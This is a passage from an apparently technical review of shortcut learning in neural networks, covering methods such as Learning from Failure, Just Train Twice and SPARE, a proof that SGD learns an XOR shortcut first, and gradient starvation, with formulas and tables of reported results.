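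The loss curves are better evidence of the order in which the network learns the cues than a single early checkpoint is. If the network gets aligned images right and conflicting ones wrong at one checkpoint, it may have adopted the colour rule, or it may have learned nothing yet about the rarer images. In the second case, the loss on conflicting images would stay near 2.30. A rising loss means that the network is becoming confident in wrong answers, as it would if it were learning to follow colour. In the swapped task, which serves as a control, conflicting images are just as rare, but their loss does not lag behind.

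The curves measure loss on the training set, which the network could lower by memorising the conflicting images one by one, so they do not show that it learned the digit's shape afterwards. Its 44.83% accuracy on new conflicting images suggests that it learned shape to some extent and also memorised. The evidence also concerns order more than speed. Nam and colleagues describe which loss fell first but do not identify the step at which colour took over during training on the digits, which lasted 100 epochs of about 235 steps each.

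### Learning from Failure

If a network fits the aligned images first, the images it gets wrong early in training should mostly be the conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues used this idea in Learning from Failure, a correction method that trains two networks side by side. The first is trained to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, and the second is trained with more weight on the images that the first gets wrong. Neither network needs the images to be labelled by colour.

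Ordinary training would not keep the first network reliant on colour, because the conflicting images have a high loss and pull it towards other evidence. The researchers therefore trained it with generalised cross-entropy:

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

As *q* approaches zero, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, which reduces the influence of images that the network gets wrong. Training therefore keeps strengthening whatever rule the network learned first. Nam and colleagues set *q* to 0.7, so an image keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient if the network gives its true label a probability of 0.9, but only 4% if that probability is 0.01.

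The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has a weight, which the researchers call its relative difficulty:

W = CE(first) / (CE(first) + CE(second))

Suppose the first network gives the correct label of a red 7 a probability of 0.02, and the second gives it 0.40. Their losses are 3.91 and 0.92, so the weight is 3.91 / 4.83, or 0.81. For a red 3, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70, the weight is only 0.03. In practice, the method uses a running average of each loss to keep the weights stable.

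The table compares accuracy on the unbiased digits after ordinary training and after group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed. Group DRO focuses training on the group with the highest loss, so it requires a colour label for every training image.

| Minority share | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| 2% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 76.30% |
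| 1% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
| 0.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |

The gain was largest with the smallest minority share, where only about 300 of the 60,000 training images were conflicting. But accuracy fell on aligned images, which an ordinary network gets almost entirely right. At a minority share of 1%, it was about 72%, as inferred from the scores on the whole test set and on its conflicting part. The corrected network would therefore do worse than an ordinary one on new data with the same bias as the training set.

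Nam and colleagues also tried the method with ordinary cross-entropy for the first network. At a minority share of 1%, accuracy was 49.90%, no better than without correction. An ordinary network learns enough about shape that its mistakes no longer identify the conflicting images. This limits the practical use of the early-learning claim, because the network learns colour first but does not keep relying mainly on it unless the loss function prolongs that period.

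The method also helped on photographs. Accuracy in classifying hair colour in the celebrity faces, averaged over the combinations of hair colour and gender, rose from 70.25% to 84.24%. The researchers also collected 2,595 photographs of six activities. The training set showed typical settings, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test set showed unusual ones. Accuracy rose from 51.85% to 62.98%. By design, that training set contains almost no conflicting examples, so the gain probably comes from giving more weight to difficult images in general.

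Someone still has to judge that the cue is easier to learn than the intended evidence. If it is not, the first network's mistakes will pick out the wrong images. Methods that stop training early to find the minority depend on the same judgement.

### Measuring ease by depth

Researchers can avoid the circularity in the swap experiment by measuring the difficulty of each feature before combining them. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) did this with prediction depth, which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur proposed in 2021. Prediction depth is the layer at which a network's prediction for a particular image settles.

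To compute an image's prediction depth, the researchers first record each layer's activity on a set of training images. At each layer, they find the 29 training images whose activity is most similar to the new image's and take a vote of their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer after which the vote no longer changes. If the votes in an eight-layer network are 3, 8, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the depth is 4. The vote settles in the early layers for easy images and in the later layers for difficult ones.

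Murali and colleagues measured the average depth for several simple two-class tasks, then built combined images with one task's picture on top as the cue and another's below as the intended evidence. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly. They then blanked out the top half and tested whether the network could still classify the image, with chance accuracy at 50%.

| Top half (depth) | Bottom half (depth) | Accuracy with top half blank |
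|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network relied on whichever half had the lower depth, and when the difference was large it used almost nothing else. This supports Nam and colleagues' explanation, because depth measures how easy a feature is to learn independently of whether the bias harms the classifier. In the last row, where the two depths are close, the results of four training runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The explanation is therefore limited when neither feature is clearly easier, because the random starting point can decide which one the network uses.

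As with the stars and moons, how easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position reveals whether a digit is odd or even. The patch would be malignant for a fully connected network and benign for one that ignores position.

Prediction depth can also help detect shortcuts without group labels. Murali and colleagues added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, in a different position for each of ten classes. The average depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the network then classified only about 8% of the unaltered characters correctly. If the task ought to be hard, a cluster of images whose predictions settle in the first few layers is suspicious. Predictions for ordinary digits also settle early, so such a cluster does not by itself prove that the network uses a shortcut, and someone still has to find out what those layers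 respond to. Murali and colleagues used heat maps for this, which have the weaknesses that Adebayo and colleagues found.

In all of the experiments with harmful cues, the cluster was visible within two epochs. In one network trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, clusters at layers 4 and 40 appeared after the first epoch and stayed about the same size, while many other images did not settle until layer 88. This fits the claim that networks learn shortcuts early, but two epochs can be hundreds or thousands of steps, so the finding does not show what happens in the first iterations.

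### Larger steps weaken the shortcut

A network that learns colour first may later stop relying on it. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that whether it does depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters.

They trained networks on coloured digits with a minority share of 2.5% until each classified the whole training set correctly. Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy on unbiased images. Across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for ResNet18, a convolutional network, and from 55.7% to 86.4% for the larger ResNet50. The range was narrower for a fully connected network, from 72.7% to 76.1%. The result was similar on the stars-and-moons images, where a fully connected network's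 accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 81.2%.

Barsbey and colleagues accept, citing a proof, that networks learn the simpler cue first at any learning rate. In their explanation, a high learning rate then makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in the colour rule. This confidence barely changes the loss on aligned images, which is already small, but it makes the loss from mistakes on conflicting images very large.

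Suppose that a batch has 98 aligned images and two conflicting ones, that there are two classes, and that the network always scores the colour's class higher than the other by the same margin, *k*, before converting the scores to probabilities. The loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) on each aligned image and log(1 + e^k) on each conflicting one. When *k* is 1, the two conflicting images account for 8% of the batch's total loss. When *k* is 5, they account for 94%. They then mostly determine the next training steps, which weaken the parts of the network that respond to colour. If the steps are small, the network can instead keep the colour rule and memorise the exceptions.

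Measurements during training fit this account. Across learning rates, networks did better on unbiased images if conflicting images had at some point made up a larger share of the loss. Barsbey and colleagues also followed individual units in a ResNet18 trained with a high learning rate. After about the tenth step, almost all the units that responded mainly to the digit continued to do so until the end of training, while many that responded mainly to colour did not. This evidence is at the scale of single iterations and concerns whether the shortcut persists more than how it forms. The link between loss share and accuracy is only a correlation, and the researchers say their explanation is far from complete.

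Other training settings had similar effects. In a separate comparison on the coloured digits, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, smaller batches gave 90.3%, and a loss that puts more emphasis on difficult examples gave 91.8%. The last result supports the idea that the effect comes from giving conflicting images more weight. In a harder task, where each photograph was paired with a digit as the cue, the same loss reached only 40.4%, compared with 47.5% for the best learning rate and 46.2% for small batches.

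Barsbey and colleagues compare the effect to Learning from Failure, because both give conflicting images more influence without requiring those images to be identified. They recommend testing any new correction method against ordinary training with a large learning rate, which is fair given the 23-point range for ResNet18. Their finding probably does not undermine Nam and colleagues' results on digits, which came from a small fully connected network, a type for which the learning rate made little difference.

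### When colour gives way to shape

Li and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why colour dominates at first and why shape sometimes replaces it. They use a two-class version of the task in which 90% of the digits from 0 to 4 are red and 90% of those from 5 to 9 are green.

Colour has an advantage early in training because it causes larger differences between the images than the digits do. Li and colleagues argue that networks first learn the features that explain the most variation in the raw data. Grouping the images by colour explains 25.4% of the variation in their pixels, while grouping them by digit explains 16.6%. The real difference is probably much larger, because the digit groups also differ in colour. With 90% of the images aligned, colour alone would make the digit grouping explain about 16.3% of the variation.

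For the rest of training, Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how more successful strategies spread through a population. Each training image is a player. Its strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly trains, which responds either to shape or to colour. Its payoff is how much its own loss falls after a training step. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and images occasionally switch strategies at random.

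The table shows payoffs from their formula at an early stage, when the network has trained the colour part much more than the shape part. (The training levels are the starting values in one of their simulations. The strength of the interaction between the two parts, 0.5, is an invented value.)

| Image's strategy | Step trains the shape part | Step trains the colour part |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.18 | −0.59 |
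| Colour | 0.30 | 0.59 |

If every image used shape, each would receive 1.18, twice the 0.59 each would receive if all used colour. But an image receives little from shape when most others use colour, and shape gives it more than colour only when more than 57% of images use shape.

If each step uses the whole training set, every image encounters the same overall mix of strategies. A population that uses colour then switches to shape only if at least 57% of images happen to switch, while one that uses shape switches back if 43% do. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a population almost always ends up using colour when random switches are very rare. With small random batches, a few images that use shape can land in the same batch and receive high payoffs there, so shape can spread from a small start. Li and colleagues also prove that the population then ends up using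 shape in the long run, provided that shape has a higher payoff than colour when every image uses it.

This explanation differs from Barsbey and colleagues', but both predict that smaller batches reduce reliance on colour. Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training one network on the whole set at once and another in batches of 128 images. After training, the gradients for individual images separated mainly by colour in the first network and mainly by digit in the second.

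On test images with the same bias as the training set, accuracy was modestly lower with the whole set (97.10%) than with batches (98.06%). A pure colour rule would score only 90% on these images, so the network trained on the whole set must have classified at least 71% of the conflicting images correctly. Training on the whole set left colour prominent in the network's gradients, but it did not prevent the network from using shape.

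The proofs also rest on strong assumptions, including that the network already contains separate parts for shape and colour. The researchers found some support for this in a network whose last hidden layer had 32 units. When they refitted the final layer with a penalty that favoured using few units, it used three units for the digit and a different one for colour. This shows that the parts were separate at the end of training in one small network, but the proofs require them to be separate from near the beginning.

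Strong pixel noise had the opposite effect to randomness in the batches. When Li and colleagues added it, the network relied more on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. In their account, the network can lower its loss on individual conflicting images by memorising their noise instead of learning their shapes.

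## A proof that gradient descent learns the shortcut first

Li and colleagues' proofs assume that the network already has separate parts for colour and shape. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, start instead from a network with small random weights. They prove that on one artificial task, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual procedure of taking gradient steps on random batches, learns the shortcut first. If conflicting examples are rare enough, the network then fails to learn the intended evidence in the time it would need without the shortcut. Their proof follows both layers of an ordinary small network as they train together. Earlier proofs, including one that a network's outputs separate aligned from conflicting examples early in training, replaced the network with a linear approximation or trained its layers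 one at a time.

### The task

Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all either +1 or −1. The first two determine the label, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule is exclusive or (XOR), which can be written as y = −x₁x₂. The third number equals the label except in a share ε of the examples (the paper writes λ for this share). The other d − 3 numbers are coin flips unrelated to the label.

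| x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₃ if aligned | x₃ if conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The third number, x₃, is a simpler cue because it predicts the label by itself. Copying x₃ gives the right label on a share 1 − ε of the examples, while x₁ or x₂ alone is right only half the time. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ works either, because it would have to be positive for both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and any weighted sum that is positive for one is negative for the other. To predict the label from x₁ and x₂, the network has to combine them nonlinearly.

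### The network

The network has one hidden layer of *p* units, and its output is

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight *a*. The network predicts +1 if the average of the units' outputs is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Such a network can represent either rule. Two units can copy x₃, and four can compute |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −2 when they are the same. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore track two quantities in each unit. The *shortcut weight* is the unit's weight on x₃. The *signal weight* measures how strongly the unit responds to the combination used to compute XOR, which is x₁ − x₂ if its output weight is positive and x₁ + x₂ if its output weight is negative.

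Each unit starts with input weights that form a random vector of small length θ, and an output weight of θ or −θ. The length is spread over *d* inputs, so a typical input weight is only about θ/√d. Each training step uses a new batch of examples and changes both layers to reduce the cross-entropy loss.

### How the shortcut gets ahead

All outputs are close to zero at first, so every example has about the same influence on the weights. The average change in a unit's shortcut weight per step is then about

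η · a · (½ − ε)

where η is the learning rate. This push does not depend on how large the shortcut weight already is, so it has its full strength from the first step.

The signal weight has no such push. For a unit that should respond to x₁ − x₂, examples where this difference is 2 push the signal weight one way, and examples where it is −2 push it the other way. These pushes cancel if the unit is active equally often in both cases. Only the signal weight the unit already has keeps them from cancelling, by making the unit active slightly more often in one case. The signal weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is small.

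Training begins with a very short phase of sign alignment. In about half the units, the shortcut weight and the output weight start with opposite signs, so the unit's contribution favours the wrong label on aligned examples. Training first changes the sign of the shortcut weight to match that of the output weight. With the settings from one of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations (*d* = 100, θ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1), a typical shortcut weight would start at about 0.001 and change by 0.0002 per step, so a misaligned weight would reach zero after about five steps.

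The shortcut weight then grows exponentially, because the output weight grows along with it and strengthens the push. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the changes per step are

shortcut weight: η · (shortcut weight + θ)

signal weight: at most η · (signal weight + θ/√d)

Both weights grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut weight gets an extra push √d times larger than the signal weight's, which acts as a head start. Suppose *d* is 10,000, θ is 0.01 and both weights start at 0.0001. By the time compounding has multiplied amounts by ten, the two formulas give a shortcut weight of 0.091 and a signal weight of at most 0.0019. The shortcut weight is already about 48 times larger, before the shortcut has begun to slow the signal weight's growth.

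At the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ for almost every input. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this matters for correction methods that stop training early and treat the network's mistakes as the conflicting examples. If such a method stops before the phase ends, the mistakes may not match those examples well.

### How the shortcut holds back the signal

The margin of an example is its label multiplied by the network's output, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Once the network relies on x₃, aligned examples have a margin of about +γ and conflicting examples have a margin of about −γ. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label, which is 1/(1 + e^margin). The table shows how this influence changes as γ grows, for ε = 0.01.

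| γ | One aligned example | One conflicting example | All aligned (99%) | All conflicting (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.118 | 0.009 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Aligned examples increase the shortcut weight and conflicting ones reduce it, so its growth slows as γ rises and stops when their total effects are equal. Both kinds of example increase the signal weight, since XOR gives the right answer for both, but their combined influence falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The aligned examples contribute almost nothing by then because the network already classifies them correctly and confidently, and the conflicting examples are too few to make up for it.

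LaBonte and Muthukumar give the length of each phase up to an unknown constant factor. The last column below sets those constants to one and uses the simulation's values of *d*, θ and η, so it is only a rough comparison of the phases.

| Phase | Order of duration | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Signs align | √(log d / d) / η | 4 |
| Shortcut grows exponentially | log log d / η | 31 |
| Shortcut slows, signal stays small | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | 152 |

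These durations support a moderate version of the claim that networks learn shortcuts in the first iterations. The direction is set within a few steps, but full reliance on the shortcut takes longer. That reliance still develops early compared with the time needed to learn XOR, which is of order log *d* / η, and the gap widens slowly as *d* grows. As *d* goes from 100 to one million, log log *d* rises from 1.5 to 2.6, while log *d* rises from 4.6 to 13.8.

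### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem is that after at most about log d / η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on aligned examples and at most d^(−C) on conflicting ones. Here *C* is a large constant, so for large *d* the network almost always copies x₃.

Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that the same kind of network can learn XOR without a shortcut from a number of examples proportional to *d* times a power of log *d*. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a similar amount of data is not enough once x₃ predicts the label. If the starting weights are extremely small, the network fails even with far more data, although they note that such small weights probably slow down the learning of XOR too.

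The most restrictive condition is that ε must shrink faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. For example, ε = 1/(log d)² qualifies, and it equals 4.7% when d is 100 and 0.5% when d is one million. The proof needs this condition because it follows training until γ is about log log d. At that margin, an aligned example's influence is about 1/log d, while the conflicting examples together have an influence of about ε. If ε were larger, the shortcut weight would stop growing before γ got that large. The first two phases do not need this condition, so the proof that the shortcut is learned first covers more cases than the proof that the signal stays suppressed.

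The theorem also requires small steps, small starting weights, many hidden units and very large batches. With all constants set to one, *d* = 100 and θ = 0.01 would require more than 2,000 units and batches of more than nine billion examples. The simulations used ten units and batches of 5,000, so they suggest that the phases occur well outside the conditions of the proof, but they do not test the theorem.

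Shortcuts may also last longest with large batches and low learning rates. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that small batches and high learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts, while training on the whole dataset at once does not and may even increase it. This agrees with Barsbey and colleagues' results on coloured digits.

The proof covers only two-layer networks, and LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that extending it to deeper ones would be difficult. It also assumes that inputs are exactly +1 or −1 and that there is one shortcut and one intended rule. It does not cover networks that start from pretrained features, such as BERT. In the proof, the network learns the shortcut first because the XOR combination is barely present in its random starting weights. A pretrained network may already contain the intended evidence in an easily usable form, in which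 case the order could be different.

### When the share of conflicting examples is fixed

In a real dataset, ε is a fixed number. The shortcut weight then stops growing when the influence of the aligned examples equals that of the conflicting ones, which happens at the margin

γ* = log((1 − ε)/ε)

At this margin, the network gives the label suggested by x₃ a probability of exactly 1 − ε, which is how often x₃ is right. The conflicting examples still have a high loss, so they keep increasing the signal weight. Their influence is small but no longer shrinks, so the signal weight can catch up.

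LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long this takes with an idealised version of a single unit. They assume that its output weight equals its shortcut weight, which has levelled off at √γ*, and that the signal weight is still too small to affect the margins. The signal weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ε(1 − ε)γ*

If it starts at w₀, it reaches the size of the shortcut weight after

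log(√γ*/w₀) / (R · η)

steps. For ε = 0.1, γ* is log 9, or 2.20, so the shortcut weight is 1.48 and *R* is 0.396. With w₀ = 0.01, the logarithm is 5.00. Dividing by *R* gives 12.6, and dividing by a learning rate of 0.05 gives about 250 steps. The table compares this with smaller minority shares.

| ε | γ* | R | Steps to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.396 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.091 | 1,180 |
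| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.014 | 8,070 |

By this estimate, rare conflicting examples delay the learning of XOR but do not prevent it. Someone who stopped training after 1,000 steps might conclude that the network can learn XOR at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.01, when it only needs more time at the smaller ε.

The simulations agree with the formula only roughly. With ε = 0.1 and the same learning rate, the signal remained suppressed in the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar plot. With larger values of ε, several of the ten units picked up the signal at around step 500. The figure of 250 steps is too low for a whole run because it excludes the steps before the shortcut weight levels off. The shortcut weight would take roughly another 250 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1.48. A signal weight closer to 0.001, which is typical at the start of the simulation, would add about 120 more. The total of about 620 steps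 has the right order of magnitude, but the idealisation is too crude to predict when a real network would change.

The formula also fails for weak shortcuts. At ε = 0.45, where x₃ only weakly predicts the label, it gives about 770 steps, three times as many as at ε = 0.1. A weaker shortcut should make XOR easier to learn, and Glasgow proved that the network learns it when x₃ is uninformative. The error comes from tying the unit's output weight to its shortcut weight, which forces a unit with a weak shortcut to learn slowly.

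Real units also behave differently from the idealised one, in which a single unit holds both weights and one overtakes the other. In the simulations with larger ε, some units specialised in XOR and others kept the shortcut, as *Complexity Matters* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) had found. LaBonte and Muthukumar see this separation as support for last-layer retraining, which can change how much each unit contributes to the output without changing what it responds to.

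The estimate also assumes that every batch is new. In practice, training usually repeats the same examples many times, so a network can memorise the conflicting ones, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did with nearly all the blond men in their training set. Memorised examples have a low loss and stop influencing the weights. The signal could then stop growing before it catches up, and more training on the same data would not help.

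### Gradient starvation

Examples lose influence on training once a network classifies them correctly, which also explains why a network might ignore useful evidence in other settings. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a model where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

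Their simplest example has two classes of points on a plane, arranged as interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a narrow gap. The network now relied on that coordinate and ignored the vertical one, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not bring back the curved boundary. No example in the second arrangement conflicts with the horizontal rule, so once the network has learned it, almost no training error remains to make the network use the vertical coordinate.

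Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation by comparing fully trained networks. If *sᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* in the data and *zⱼ\** is the trained network's response to feature *j*, then feature *i* starves feature *j* when

dzⱼ\* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making one of two features stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The proof applies when the features have different strengths and training couples them, meaning that examples that teach the network one feature also contain some of the other.

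This theorem complements LaBonte and Muthukumar's. It applies to networks of any depth, but only if they are so wide that their internal features hardly change during training. Such a network only adjusts how much it uses the features it started with, whereas in the XOR case the network has to build a new one. The definition also compares final results, so it does not capture which feature the network learns first or how many steps learning takes. A "feature" here is a mathematical pattern in how the untrained network responds to the data, and it may not correspond to anything as recognisable as colour or shape.

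The theory led to a correction method called spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the network's squared outputs to the loss:

Σ log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) + (c/2) · Σ f(x)²

The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raises the loss for large outputs, so the network cannot become extremely confident in the shortcut, and aligned examples keep some of their influence. In the formula from the XOR task, an example has an influence of 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

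Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on red and green digits, with the same two classes as in Li and colleagues' task. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but for only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. When shown only the colours, without the digits, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

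They compare the situation to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They consider this failure to learn chess a bigger problem than the use of the arrows.

The coloured digits are weak evidence for starvation, however, because the researchers gave 25% of the images a wrong label. Shape predicts the given label only 75% of the time, while colour does so 80% or 90% of the time. A network that had learned both cues perfectly would still do best on the training data by following colour whenever they disagreed. It would then do poorly on the test data because colour was the better predictor in training, even without starvation. The researchers also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, as they did for the other methods they compared, which they acknowledge is not possible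 in general.

Their results on the celebrity photographs avoid the first problem, since the visible hair is better evidence of hair colour than gender is. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. But for this task they used a modified penalty that pulls the outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero, and they tuned that value and the penalty's strength separately for blond and dark hair. The worst group is blond men, and blond hair is the rarer class, so some of the gain may come from correcting the class imbalance.

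## Parity and staircase tasks: when early training does not reveal the shortcut

Learning from Failure uses a special loss to keep one network reliant on the shortcut. It treats that network's mistakes as the examples where the shortcut conflicts with the intended evidence, and gives them more weight. Several later methods stop ordinary training early instead of using a special loss. These methods do well on standard benchmarks but can fail when a network learns the shortcut and the intended evidence at the same time.

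### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each of these examples many times and includes every other example once.
4. Train a final network on the new set in the ordinary way.

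The first network has to stop early because it would otherwise fit the conflicting examples too, which could leave the error set empty.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In Waterbirds, birds cut out of photographs appear on land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the 4,795 training images have a background that matches the bird's habitat. Of the three methods compared, only group DRO uses group labels for the training examples.

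| Dataset | Cue | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic online comments | mention of a demographic group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary training.

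The error set matched the minority only loosely. In Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about 53% of the set were waterbirds on water, which are aligned examples. The first network probably misclassified them because waterbirds are rare, at 23% of the training images. When the researchers removed these aligned images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Some of the method's benefit therefore came from correcting the imbalance between the two classes.

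On Waterbirds, the method also worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, which is not very early. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on the celebrity faces, below the figures for ordinary training in the table. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) similarly reports that without group labels for choosing the settings, the method did no better than ordinary training on three of four datasets. The exception was a version of MNIST, probably because the task is so simple.

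Choosing the settings does not take many labels, though. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%.

### Separating the groups by early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, gave this approach a theoretical basis. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature (the intended evidence), a spurious cue and random noise. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of inputs, with a strength *s*. A wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training, so what each feature adds to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps, *t*:

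core feature: k · t · s²(core) · n(class) / n

cue: k · t · s²(cue) · (n(same) − n(other)) / n

Here *k* is a constant, *n* is the number of training examples, and n(class) is the number of those in the class. The last two counts are the number of examples with the cue in that class and the number with the cue in the other class.

Suppose 1,000 examples are split equally between two classes, and 5% are conflicting. Each cue then appears in 475 examples of its usual class and 25 of the other. The core feature has strength 1, and the table leaves out the common factor k · t. Positive outputs are correct.

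| s²(cue) | From core feature | From cue | Output, aligned | Output, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | −0.40 |

With the stronger cue, the network misclassifies the conflicting examples, so its mistakes identify them. With the weaker cue, collecting mistakes would miss these examples because the network gets them right by a small margin, but its outputs on them are still well below those on the aligned examples. Yang and colleagues prove that early outputs separate nearly all the aligned examples from the conflicting ones, as long as the gap is large compared with the noise and both the number of examples and the width of the network are larger than the number of input dimensions.

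Their method, SPARE (short for "separate early and resample"), uses this gap. It trains a network for one or two epochs, then groups the examples in each class into clusters with similar outputs. The second stage of training draws from small clusters more often than ordinary training would. If a class has clusters of 450 and 50 examples, the basic setting draws from both equally often, and a stronger setting draws from the smaller one nine times as often.

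Worst-group accuracy was higher than with Just Train Twice on all four benchmarks. The coloured digits here have five classes and a minority share of 0.5%. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with two cues, the background and a nearby object such as a fireplug or a cow.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
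| Celebrity faces | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

On the celebrity faces, Just Train Twice's groups mainly reflected hair colour (the label), while SPARE's mainly reflected gender (the cue). This fits the Waterbirds result, where the error set contained many aligned images from the rarer class.

For these benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still used group labels to choose the epoch for clustering. They had no such labels for Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, so they looked at the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. They noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%, but judging from these percentages, the group may have had as few as 26 test photographs.

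### Parity and staircase functions

Colour and background are easy cues. To study harder ones, Qiu, Kuang and Goel's *Complexity Matters* uses artificial tasks in which the difficulty of the cue and of the intended evidence can be set separately. As in the exclusive-or task, each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label is a function of some of the numbers, the cue is a different function of others, and the rest are noise. The paper's λ is the share of aligned examples, so λ = 1 − ε.

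They used two families of functions. A *parity* function multiplies its inputs together. The exclusive-or rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof is a parity of two inputs with the sign reversed. A *staircase* function adds up products of increasing length, which for three inputs gives

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

and its value is +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity | Staircase sum | Staircase |
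|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
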